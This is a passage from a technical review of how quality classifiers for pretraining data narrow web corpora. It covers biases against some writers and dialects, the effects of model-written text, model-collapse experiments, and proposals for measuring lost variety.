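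They first tried the test on text they had corrupted by shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of documents. A model trained on less corrupted data usually did better on more corrupted data than a model trained on that more corrupted data, unless the first model had seen no shuffled documents at all. The classifier's score bands showed no such order. Models trained on middle-scoring pages predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%, possibly because the middle pages were more varied.

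Shuffled tokens are a much cruder defect than any difference between two readable web pages, so the test may be too demanding. Still, the result is consistent with a classifier that sorts pages largely by style and subject. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using filters to remove bad data at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset.

### Filtered datasets carry a signature

Datasets built from the same crawls can be told apart, which suggests that filters remove more than noise. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to identify which dataset a text came from. It was right 74.8% of the time for C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, three datasets with similar basic filtering, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the three options were DCLM's dataset, FineWeb-Edu and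 one of five others, accuracy was between 84.6% and 94.1%.

People find it much harder than the model to tell datasets apart. Two machine learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb, then sorted 100 new texts by dataset. Their average accuracy was 63%, compared with 88% for the model.

The signature has several sources. For C4 and FineWeb, accuracy fell to 72.4% after Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and other formatting, and to 63.5% when a simpler classifier used only word counts. It fell only to 83.2% when GPT-4o-mini rewrote every text but kept its format, compared with 66.0% when the rewrite also avoided unnecessary formatting.

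A signature doesn't prove that a dataset is narrow. DCLM's text is easy to recognise partly because its text extractor often puts line breaks between sentences, and those breaks don't depend on which pages the classifier chose. A better sign of narrowness is how well a model trained on one dataset predicts text from elsewhere. Mansour and Heckel trained models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens from each dataset and measured their perplexity on Paloma, a benchmark of varied text that includes Twitter, Reddit, code and academic writing. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

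| Training text | Perplexity on FineWeb | On FineWeb-Edu | On DCLM | On Paloma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 34.4 | 28.9 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 45.1 | 23.7 | 57.2 | 66.3 |
| DCLM | 41.4 | 28.9 | 32.3 | 42.2 |
| Equal mix of seven datasets | 34.8 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 41.2 |

FineWeb-Edu is FineWeb filtered by the educational classifier, so comparing the first two rows nearly isolates that filter's effect. The filter made the model better at predicting educational pages, but 31% worse on ordinary FineWeb pages and 22% worse on Paloma. DCLM's filter is just as strict, yet the DCLM model did well on Paloma, perhaps because the filter's positive examples include Reddit answers or because DCLM's extractor preserves more of the layout. So strict filtering doesn't always harm breadth by this measure, and mixing datasets recovered most of what single datasets lacked.

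The signature also appears in text generated by models trained on the data. Mansour and Heckel took three public models, each trained on RefinedWeb, DCLM's dataset or FineWeb-Edu, and generated 8,192 texts from each, starting from a single token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of the generated texts to the right dataset, almost the same as its 89.76% on the original texts. If people publish such text, a later crawl will partly reflect what the earlier filter selected.

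### Whose writing goes missing

The earliest detailed audit examined the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description as a classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools.

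Articles scored higher if the school was larger or in a richer, more urban or better-educated area. Each effect was small. Doubling local home values raised the average score by about 1 percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. Combined, these estimates imply that a school in a fully urban county, where half of local adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 11 points higher than one in a county that is 80% rural, where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools.

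Subject had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points. The filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets, so these differences in score did not help it select accurate text. It also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below nonfiction.

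Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended this kind of audit to 10.3 million websites and used the sites' "about" pages to identify who ran them. They applied ten quality and language filters to one other page from each site. Selecting the top tenth of pages with a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit would keep 43% of those from game developers' sites, more than quadrupling their share of the corpus. Dropping only the bottom tenth would remove 31% of pages from home inspectors' sites.

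Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters they tested favoured individuals' writing over the polished writing of organisations, even when both wrote about the same topics. They had expected the opposite. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The team also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its filter scores, although language filters often rejected English pages from Asia, partly because those pages also contained other languages.

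Both audits used older filters. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined how newer filters affect text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. An automatic classifier labelled 0.03% of FineWeb documents as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents. By the formula above, such documents pass the educational filter at about a thirtieth of the average rate.

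That figure is rough because the labels are often wrong. The classifier was trained on tweets, and native speakers who checked a sample of the C4 texts it selected found features of African American Language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a quality filter should remove. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web texts, and 13 were more likely to remove texts labelled as African American Language than texts in mainstream white American English.

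Filters for harmful content can add to these losses, but an auditor should count them separately from quality classifiers. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found that a widely used list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. In a sample weighted towards cases where automated systems disagreed, human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that such filters flagged. Quality filters leave most toxic text in place, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), so they don't replace filters for harmful content.

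### When model-written pages take the space

Model-written text could make the narrowing worse if a filter rejects human pages in unusual styles but accepts uniform explanations by chatbots. No published study seems to have measured both effects in the same corpus, so this is an inference from separate results. Dolezal and colleagues found that pages with AI text were more alike than other pages, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting a low-scoring page in an encyclopedic style can lift it over the cut-off.

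Suppose that in the three-genre example, models wrote 240 of every 1,000 pages, all of them explanations that pass the filter at the same 30% rate as human-written explanations. People wrote the other 760, in the same mix of genres as before.

| Pages | In the crawl | Kept | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written explanations | 240 | 72.0 | 50.2% |
| Human explanations | 152 | 45.6 | 31.8% |
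| Human news | 228 | 18.2 | 12.7% |
| Human personal writing | 380 | 7.6 | 5.3% |

The filter alone reduces personal writing from 50% to 10.6% of the human text. The model-written explanations then halve that share, to 5.3% of the whole corpus. A matched test would not detect this, because its pass-rate ratio would be 1.

If only 60 of the 240 pages were explanations and the rest were adverts that failed the filter, personal writing would make up 8.5% of the corpus. Models could also help some content pass the filter. Someone whose rambling account of a boiler repair would fail might ask a chatbot to tidy it. The facts would then reach the corpus without the person's way of writing.

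### Ways to keep more of the crawl

One remedy is to combine classifiers that favor different pages. Su and colleagues compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated as high quality in one 2021 crawl. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier selected, both selected only 10.1%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier alone selected 35.4%, and DCLM's alone selected 54.4%. A developer who uses only one of them therefore discards millions of pages that the other rates as high quality.

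Nemotron-CC rates each page with three classifiers and uses the highest rating. In a test on 13 crawls, this method classed 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 9% to 14% for the individual classifiers. Keeping more text did not lower benchmark results in this test. A model trained on the larger selection averaged 59.4 on ten benchmarks, while models trained on a single classifier's selection averaged between 58.0 and 58.4.

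Su and colleagues also found that their rule-based filters removed 18.1% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as good, so they stopped applying those rules to high-scoring pages. The finished dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text after deduplication, about four times as many as DCLM has.

Combining classifiers helps only with pages that at least one of them scores highly. A diary that all three score poorly stays in the lowest group. Su and colleagues had a language model rewrite that group in Wikipedia's style, which raised average benchmark results from 52.5 to 54.0. They did not check how much variety or accuracy the rewriting lost. Replacing the originals with the rewrites keeps some of the diary's content but replaces the writer's style with a model's.

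A developer can also sample pages by score instead of using a fixed cut-off. OpenAI did this for GPT-3, and *The Pile* (2021), an open collection of training text, followed the same method with a gentler setting. The filter keeps a page with score s with the probability

(2 − s)^(−α)

With α = 3, the setting for the Pile, a page with a score of 0 has a 12.5% chance of staying, a page with 0.5 has a 30% chance, and a page with 1 always stays. With α = 9, the setting for GPT-3, the first two chances fall to 0.2% and 2.6%. On the Pile's crawl data, α = 3 kept 23.9% of pages, and α = 9 would have kept 6.0%. Every kind of page has some chance of staying, including junk, so rules should remove the obvious junk first.

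Mixing by domain directly controls each genre's share of the data. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts web pages by topic and format, adjusts the proportions, and combines this with quality filtering. In the three-genre example, a developer could keep the top 9.4% of each genre, which would leave the mix at 20%, 30% and 50%. Since 30% of each genre is good, every page kept could be good if the classifier ranks pages correctly within each genre.

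The developer still has to choose the proportions. The crawl's own mix contains too much advertising to be a sensible target, and tuning the proportions on benchmarks could bring back the preferences the developer wanted to avoid. Domain labels also don't capture differences within a domain. A quota for personal writing could fill up with chatbot-written blogs, or exclude every post in African American Language.

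### Measuring what the corpus lost

An auditor should measure the variety of the text just before and just after the quality classifier, on samples with the same number of tokens. Each measure misses some kinds of variety, so using several is better than using one.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Different word pairs as a share of all pairs (Distinct-2) | Repeated wording | Many versions of one article in different words |
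| Compressed size divided by original size | Copied passages and templates | Similar ideas in new wording |
| Average similarity of page embeddings | Pages that cover the same ground | Small groups that disappear; often style |
| Effective number of genres | Shifts between known genres | Narrowing within a genre |
| Pass rate for each group of writers | Whose pages the filter removes | Groups without labels, or with wrong ones |
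| Accuracy of a classifier at telling kept pages from the original sample | Almost any systematic change | Whether the change is a loss |
| Perplexity of a trained model on varied text | Kinds of text the model predicts poorly | Anything absent from the test text |

Equal sample sizes matter most for Distinct-2, because common word pairs repeat more often in a larger sample, which lowers the ratio even when the writing is just as varied.

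A filter can remove a small group of pages entirely and barely change the average similarity between pages, however unusual the group's writing is. If the group makes up 1% of pages, only about 2% of random pairs include one of its pages (1 − 0.99²).

The effective number of genres summarises how evenly text is spread. To calculate it, take each genre's share q and compute

exp(−Σ q × ln q)

The number is 3 when three genres are equally common and 1 when the corpus has only one genre. In the three-genre example without model-written pages, it falls from 2.8 to 2.4. That drop looks small even though the filter removed 98% of personal writing, so an auditor should also report each genre's pass rate.

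No automatic measure can show whether the missing pages were worth keeping, so people should read a random sample of rejected pages without seeing their scores. If they judge 30 of 300 rejected pages to be good, the true share is probably between about 7% and 14%. Even the lower figure would matter for a filter as strict as FineWeb-Edu's, which rejects 92% of its input. If 10% of the rejected pages are good, they make up 9.2% of all pages, more than the 8% that the filter keeps.

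## Train on the filtered text and see whether later models hold up

Pass rates and samples of rejected pages describe only the corpus. To test whether a filter protects later models, researchers have to train a model on filtered text, use it to generate part of the next corpus, filter that corpus, and repeat.

### Filtering by authorship

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) ran such a loop with two small models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They cut the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2 into passages of 512 tokens and fine-tuned each model to produce the human-written second half of a passage from the first half. The fine-tuned model, generation 0, then wrote its own second half for every passage, and those continuations became the training text for generation 1. Each generation started again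 from the original pretrained model, and the loop ran to generation 9.

They first ran the loop without human continuations or filtering. Generation 0 had a perplexity of about 29.3 for GPT-2 and 13.4 for SmolLM2 on human-written test articles. The table shows how much worse generation 9 was for each method of choosing tokens.

| How the model chose tokens | GPT-2, generation 9 | SmolLM2, generation 9 |
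|---|---|---|
| Always the likeliest token | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| Beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| At random from the 50 likeliest (top-k) | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| At random from the likeliest 95% (nucleus) | 49.0 | 21.8 |
| At random, slightly favouring likely tokens (temperature 0.9) | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| At random from all tokens | 58.6 | 14.8 |

Beam search, which Shumailov and colleagues used in their collapse experiment, was among the most damaging decoding methods. Sampling from all tokens was the safest method for SmolLM2 but the worst of the random methods for GPT-2, whose text stayed varied but became incoherent. The rate of decline therefore depends heavily on the model and its settings, so we cannot infer a rate for the web from any single experiment.

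Drayson and colleagues then mixed human continuations back in and hid which texts were human. They trained a detector on text from 27 language models and calibrated its probabilities to match how often it was right. It correctly classified 94.8% of ordinary test texts. On unfamiliar domains, where GPT-4 had written half the texts, it classified 86.1% correctly.

They didn't delete the flagged texts. For each text, the detector gives a probability q that a model wrote it, and the chance of drawing the text for the next training set is proportional to

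(1 − q)^b, with b = 1 + 0.8674 / (1 − 0.8674) ≈ 7.5

where 0.8674 is the threshold at which the detector best separated human and machine text. A text with q = 0.1 is about 84 times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.5. This is close to a strict filter, and it also excludes most human text that the detector is unsure about. The new training set has 1.5 times as many texts as the pool, with at most ten copies of any one text.

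The next table gives the perplexities for a pool with one third human text, one third text from the latest model and one third from earlier generations.

| Model and method | Generation 0 | Generation 9, whole pool | Generation 9, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, top-k | 29.22 | 31.33 | 29.47 |
| GPT-2, all tokens | 29.26 | 31.82 | 29.74 |
| SmolLM2, top-k | 13.36 | 14.00 | 13.51 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.36 | 13.95 | 13.62 |

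Most of the protection came from the human text. With top-k sampling, GPT-2's perplexity rose by 19 points when all the continuations were synthetic, but by only 2 points when a third were human. Resampling then removed most of the remaining increase.

When the pool was half human and half synthetic, training on all of it still made the models worse over the generations. But after resampling, they did better than models trained only on the human half. Drayson and colleagues took this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful, and they repeated the work with models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

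The resampled model's extra training could also explain the result. An equal mix has twice as many texts as its human half, and resampling draws 1.5 times as many as the mix contains, so the resampled model trains on three times as many texts as the human-only model. If the detector works well, most of those are repeated human texts. A fairer comparison would give the human-only model three passes over its data.

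Filtering works only if the detector can separate human text from model-generated text. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of a classifier that guesses at random between generations. It discards half the data but, like any filter with a pass-rate ratio of 1, leaves the human share unchanged.

### How accurate a selector has to be

A selector can also ignore authorship and keep whatever generated text is correct. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how accurate it has to be in a simple case. A model labels examples with one of two answers and gets a share p of them wrong. The selector keeps a share φ of the correct labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones, and a new model trains on what remains. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if

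p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if p is above that limit. The reason is that the new model learns whatever most of its labels say. The selector keeps (1 − p)φ correct labels and pψ wrong ones per example, and the correct ones are in the majority exactly when p is below the limit.

Suppose the selector keeps 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. The limit on the share of wrong labels is then 0.8. If 700 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the selector keeps 240 correct labels and 140 wrong ones, and training succeeds. If 850 are wrong, it keeps 120 correct and 170 wrong, and training fails. Without selection, the limit is 0.5.

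ψ/φ is itself a pass-rate ratio, for wrong and correct answers. A quality classifier that can't recognise errors has a ratio near 1, so it offers no more protection than keeping everything. Zhang and colleagues found roughly this when curation pipelines failed to separate faulty machine text from clean text of the same kind.

Real tasks don't have such a sharp limit, but selection still helped in experiments by Feng and colleagues. They trained a small model to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix, and 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the truth. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities could not identify the good answers.

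New models trained on 10 million unselected answers did worse than the original, which had trained on 200,000 examples. Keeping only the accurate answers nearly doubled the accuracy. New models beat the original even when the selector kept every accurate answer and roughly half of the inaccurate ones.

Choosing news summaries was harder. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a news dataset and had it summarise all the articles. They then trained new models on summaries selected in several ways.

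- Selecting the eighth that best matched the professional summaries produced a better model than training on every professional summary in the dataset.
- Selecting the summaries that Llama 2 itself found most predictable also beat the original model.
- Selecting with Llama 3, which writes better summaries than Llama 2, worked no better than choosing at random.

A more capable model is therefore not necessarily a better selector, which matters for classifiers trained on a large model's grades. Llama 2's success at selecting its own text is also limited evidence, because the selected summaries covered articles it had not trained on and so added new information.

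The condition for p is hard to apply to web pages. Unlike an eigenvalue, which is either right or wrong, a page can be accurate in one paragraph and false in the next, and there is usually no reference answer to check it against. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* studies selection in linear regression and finds that its benefit depends on the amount of synthetic data and on how selective and biased the verifier is. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a model trained on data chosen by a weak selector did best with about 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more.

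### What happens when every round has the same preference

Quality classifiers mostly select by preference rather than correctness. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of such selection over many rounds of training in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind image generators whose users see several pictures and publish their favourite, which then becomes training data.

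Let r(x) be the preference score of item x. If people choose from a large number of candidates and the next model learns the chosen items perfectly, each round changes the probability of x to

new p(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

So e^r works as a multiplier, and an item becomes more common only if its multiplier is above the current average.

The earlier crawl was 20% explanations, 30% news and 50% personal writing. If their multipliers are 2, 1.5 and 1, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.35, so the first round raises explanations from 20% to 20% × 2/1.35 = 29.6%. The last column is the effective number of genres.

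| Round | Explanations | News | Personal writing | Average multiplier | Effective genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 1.35 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 29.6% | 33.3% | 37.0% | 1.46 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 51.4% | 32.5% | 16.1% | 1.68 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 69.7% | 24.8% | 5.4% | 1.82 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 92.0% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 1.96 | 1.3 |

News gains share at first, then loses it once the average multiplier rises above 1.5, the multiplier for news. The genres are also more evenly mixed after one round than at the start, so an auditor who measured variety only at that point would see an improvement.

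In each round, the multiplier's average rises by its variance divided by its current average, which is 0.1525/1.35 ≈ 0.11 in the first round. The average keeps rising until all the text has the same score. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average approaches the highest value present at the start and that the variance goes to zero. In the example, the variance falls from 0.15 to 0.02 by round 10.

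They also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, a model generated 50,000 pictures, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the user preferred pictures that a classifier recognised as planes, the model ended up producing only planes. When the user preferred pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class, the mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A quality score with no explicit preference for a genre could skew the mix of genres in the same way.

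### How far a web filter resembles this loop

The update has the same form as the earlier formula for a genre's share after filtering, with pass rates in place of e^r. A developer who filters every new crawl with the same classifier, while earlier models write much of that crawl, therefore applies a similar preference repeatedly. But the web differs from the closed loop in several ways.

People keep writing, so every new crawl contains human-written pages. Suppose those pages always have the original mix of genres, the model-written pages have the mix of the last filtered corpus, and the filter applies the same multipliers to both. The corpus then settles at the following mix instead of narrowing without limit.

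| Model-written share of each crawl | Explanations | News | Personal writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| 24% | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| 75% | 65% | 21% | 14% |

The loop adds little to the filter's single-round effect at the August 2026 prevalence, but it more than doubles the share of explanations at a prevalence of 75%. In the experiment with confident pictures, Ferbach and colleagues found that the classes stayed roughly equal when two thirds of every training set was real, although average confidence still rose.

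The effect of repeated filtering also depends on whether the filter keeps text above a fixed score or keeps a fixed share of the text. If a model trained on filtered text copied it perfectly, all its output would pass a fixed cut-off like FineWeb-Edu's, and filtering again would remove nothing. DCLM's rule of keeping the top tenth would still discard nine tenths of that output, narrowing the corpus further. Real models make errors and people ask them for all kinds of text, so a fixed cut-off would still remove some of their output.

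Developers also keep old crawls, and *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found further evidence that choices like this about how to use the available data can contain collapse. Old text slows changes in the genre mix for the same reason that new human text does. But if the old corpus went through the same filter, it is already skewed toward the kinds of text that filter tends to keep.

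Classifiers change as well, and different developers use different ones. This could spread the selection over more kinds of text, since the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers agree on only about a tenth of the pages that either selects. But a new classifier may be trained on a newer model's grades or on pages its predecessor selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models preferences that change along with the generator, and identifies two risks, preference drift and a collapse in diversity. Real data helps stabilise that system too.

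### Authorship or quality?

Filtering by authorship and filtering by quality make different mistakes, even when both work as intended.

| Page | Authorship detector | Quality classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent chatbot article with false facts | Removes it | Often keeps it |
| Accurate, useful rewrite by a model | Removes it | Often keeps it |
| Human-written spam | Keeps it | Removes it |
| Rambling but informative human account | Keeps it | Often removes it |

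Only the detector directly limits how much text from earlier models gets back into the corpus. At its benchmark error rates on English pages, running the open Pangram detector first would cut the model-written share in the 75% case above to about 47%. If the detector's errors are unrelated to genre, the corpus would then settle at 41% explanations, 32% news and 27% personal writing, which is almost twice as much personal writing as with the quality filter alone.

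A filter that removes model-written text also removes useful synthetic text, such as the kind of rephrased pages that sped up training for Kang and colleagues. A developer can still get this benefit by removing model-written pages from the crawl and then adding synthetic text of known origin.

Filtering by quality between model generations can work if the score measures the right thing. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested generators of medical data that trained repeatedly on their own output. For images, keeping only high-fidelity synthetic samples preserved quality better than unfiltered mixing, even when only 25% of the training data was real. Generating more synthetic data without this filter did not help. But the filter measured fidelity to real medical images, which is much closer to the goal of that training than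 an educational score is to the goal of accurate and varied web text.

### Experiments at pretraining scale

The larger experiments with real quality filters train only one generation of models. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. FineWeb-Edu gave better results on tests of school and academic knowledge, and DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. A mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM nearly matched the better dataset on most of these tests. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens beat models trained on random pages across eight tasks.

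Such gains may partly come from text that resembles the tests. To examine this, *Gaperon* hid 35 benchmark documents among 99,965 FineWeb pages and ranked them all with four quality classifiers, including DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's. It concluded that a classifier's training data can strongly affect the risk of benchmark contamination. A later model could therefore keep its benchmark scores while getting worse at other things.

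In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) questioned whether filtering helps at all when compute is plentiful. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and compared the whole sample with five filtered versions. The full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1% of the sample, and the looser RefinedWeb rules kept 13%. They trained models of different sizes for different numbers of passes over the data and measured loss on three other datasets, including FineWeb-Edu.

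Filtering worked better for small models, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually beat every filtered version. The comparison puts the DCLM filter at a disadvantage because it left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to repeat the same text a huge number of times. Data is much less scarce for a developer with trillions of tokens. When Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to DCLM's whole 240-trillion-token pool, they estimated that unfiltered text would beat text filtered with RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ operations, or 2,000 times the largest training run they cite.

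They also deliberately added documents with their words in random order. These made small models worse, but given enough training, a 330-million-parameter model did better with them than without them, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. With eight times as much, the largest amount tested, the model had not caught up when training stopped. The shuffled documents still contain information about which words occur together.

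This suggests that obvious nonsense, the kind of machine text that filters remove most reliably, may do little lasting harm to a large model. Mohri and colleagues expect more harm from false statements that look like good text, such as many pages that give Copenhagen as the capital of France. They found few such statements. In a keyword search on four school and university subjects, documents that supported the correct answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. But their pool ended before 2023, and they say it is unclear whether AI-generated text will be harmful.

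Synthetic text has had mixed effects in pretraining. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that pretrained models got worse as the proportion of synthetic data rose. Kang and colleagues, however, found a benefit from moderate amounts of rephrased text. Both groups studied the effect of adding synthetic text, so neither tested whether a web filter removes the harmful part.

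### What small fine-tuning studies cannot show

No published experiment seems to have repeated pretraining over several generations with a real quality classifier filtering the text between them. The fine-tuning loop by Drayson and colleagues leaves out much of what could go wrong, because every generation starts from the same pretrained GPT-2 and everything it learned in its original training. If each generation were pretrained from scratch, the next model couldn't learn a fact that had disappeared from the corpus.

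Their models also continue the same human-written openings in every generation, so the topics can't disappear. On the web, people and models choose what to write about, and a rare topic can vanish because nobody asks a chatbot about it. The synthetic text comes from one small model at a time. The test articles all come from Wikipedia, which is unusually tidy writing, so a filter could pass this test while removing most of the diaries, dialects and forum posts from a crawl.

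Detection was probably also easier, because GPT-2's long continuations are less like human writing than a page drafted by a person and polished by a current chatbot. And the decline within nine generations of fine-tuning is weak evidence of how fast models would decline in pretraining, where each corpus also contains old pages and text from many competing models.

A better test would pretrain each generation of models from scratch on a mixture of crawl text and text written by the previous generation of models. Separate runs would use a quality classifier, a detector, both, no filter, and random deletion. Random deletion shows how much of a filter's effect comes from having less data. All runs should use the same number of training tokens, and the prompts for new text should vary between generations so that topics can disappear.

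With four generations and two models per run, this requires 40 models, about a fifth of the 192 that Hugging Face trained to compare crawls. Models of the same size as Hugging Face's would each need 27 billion tokens after filtering. A filter that keeps a tenth of the text would therefore need a pool of 270 billion tokens, and if models wrote 24% of the pool, the previous generation would have to produce about 65 billion tokens. The researchers should then test each generation on rare facts and varied human writing as well as on benchmarks, because a filter that favours the same kinds of text in every generation can raise the average score while other kinds disappear.
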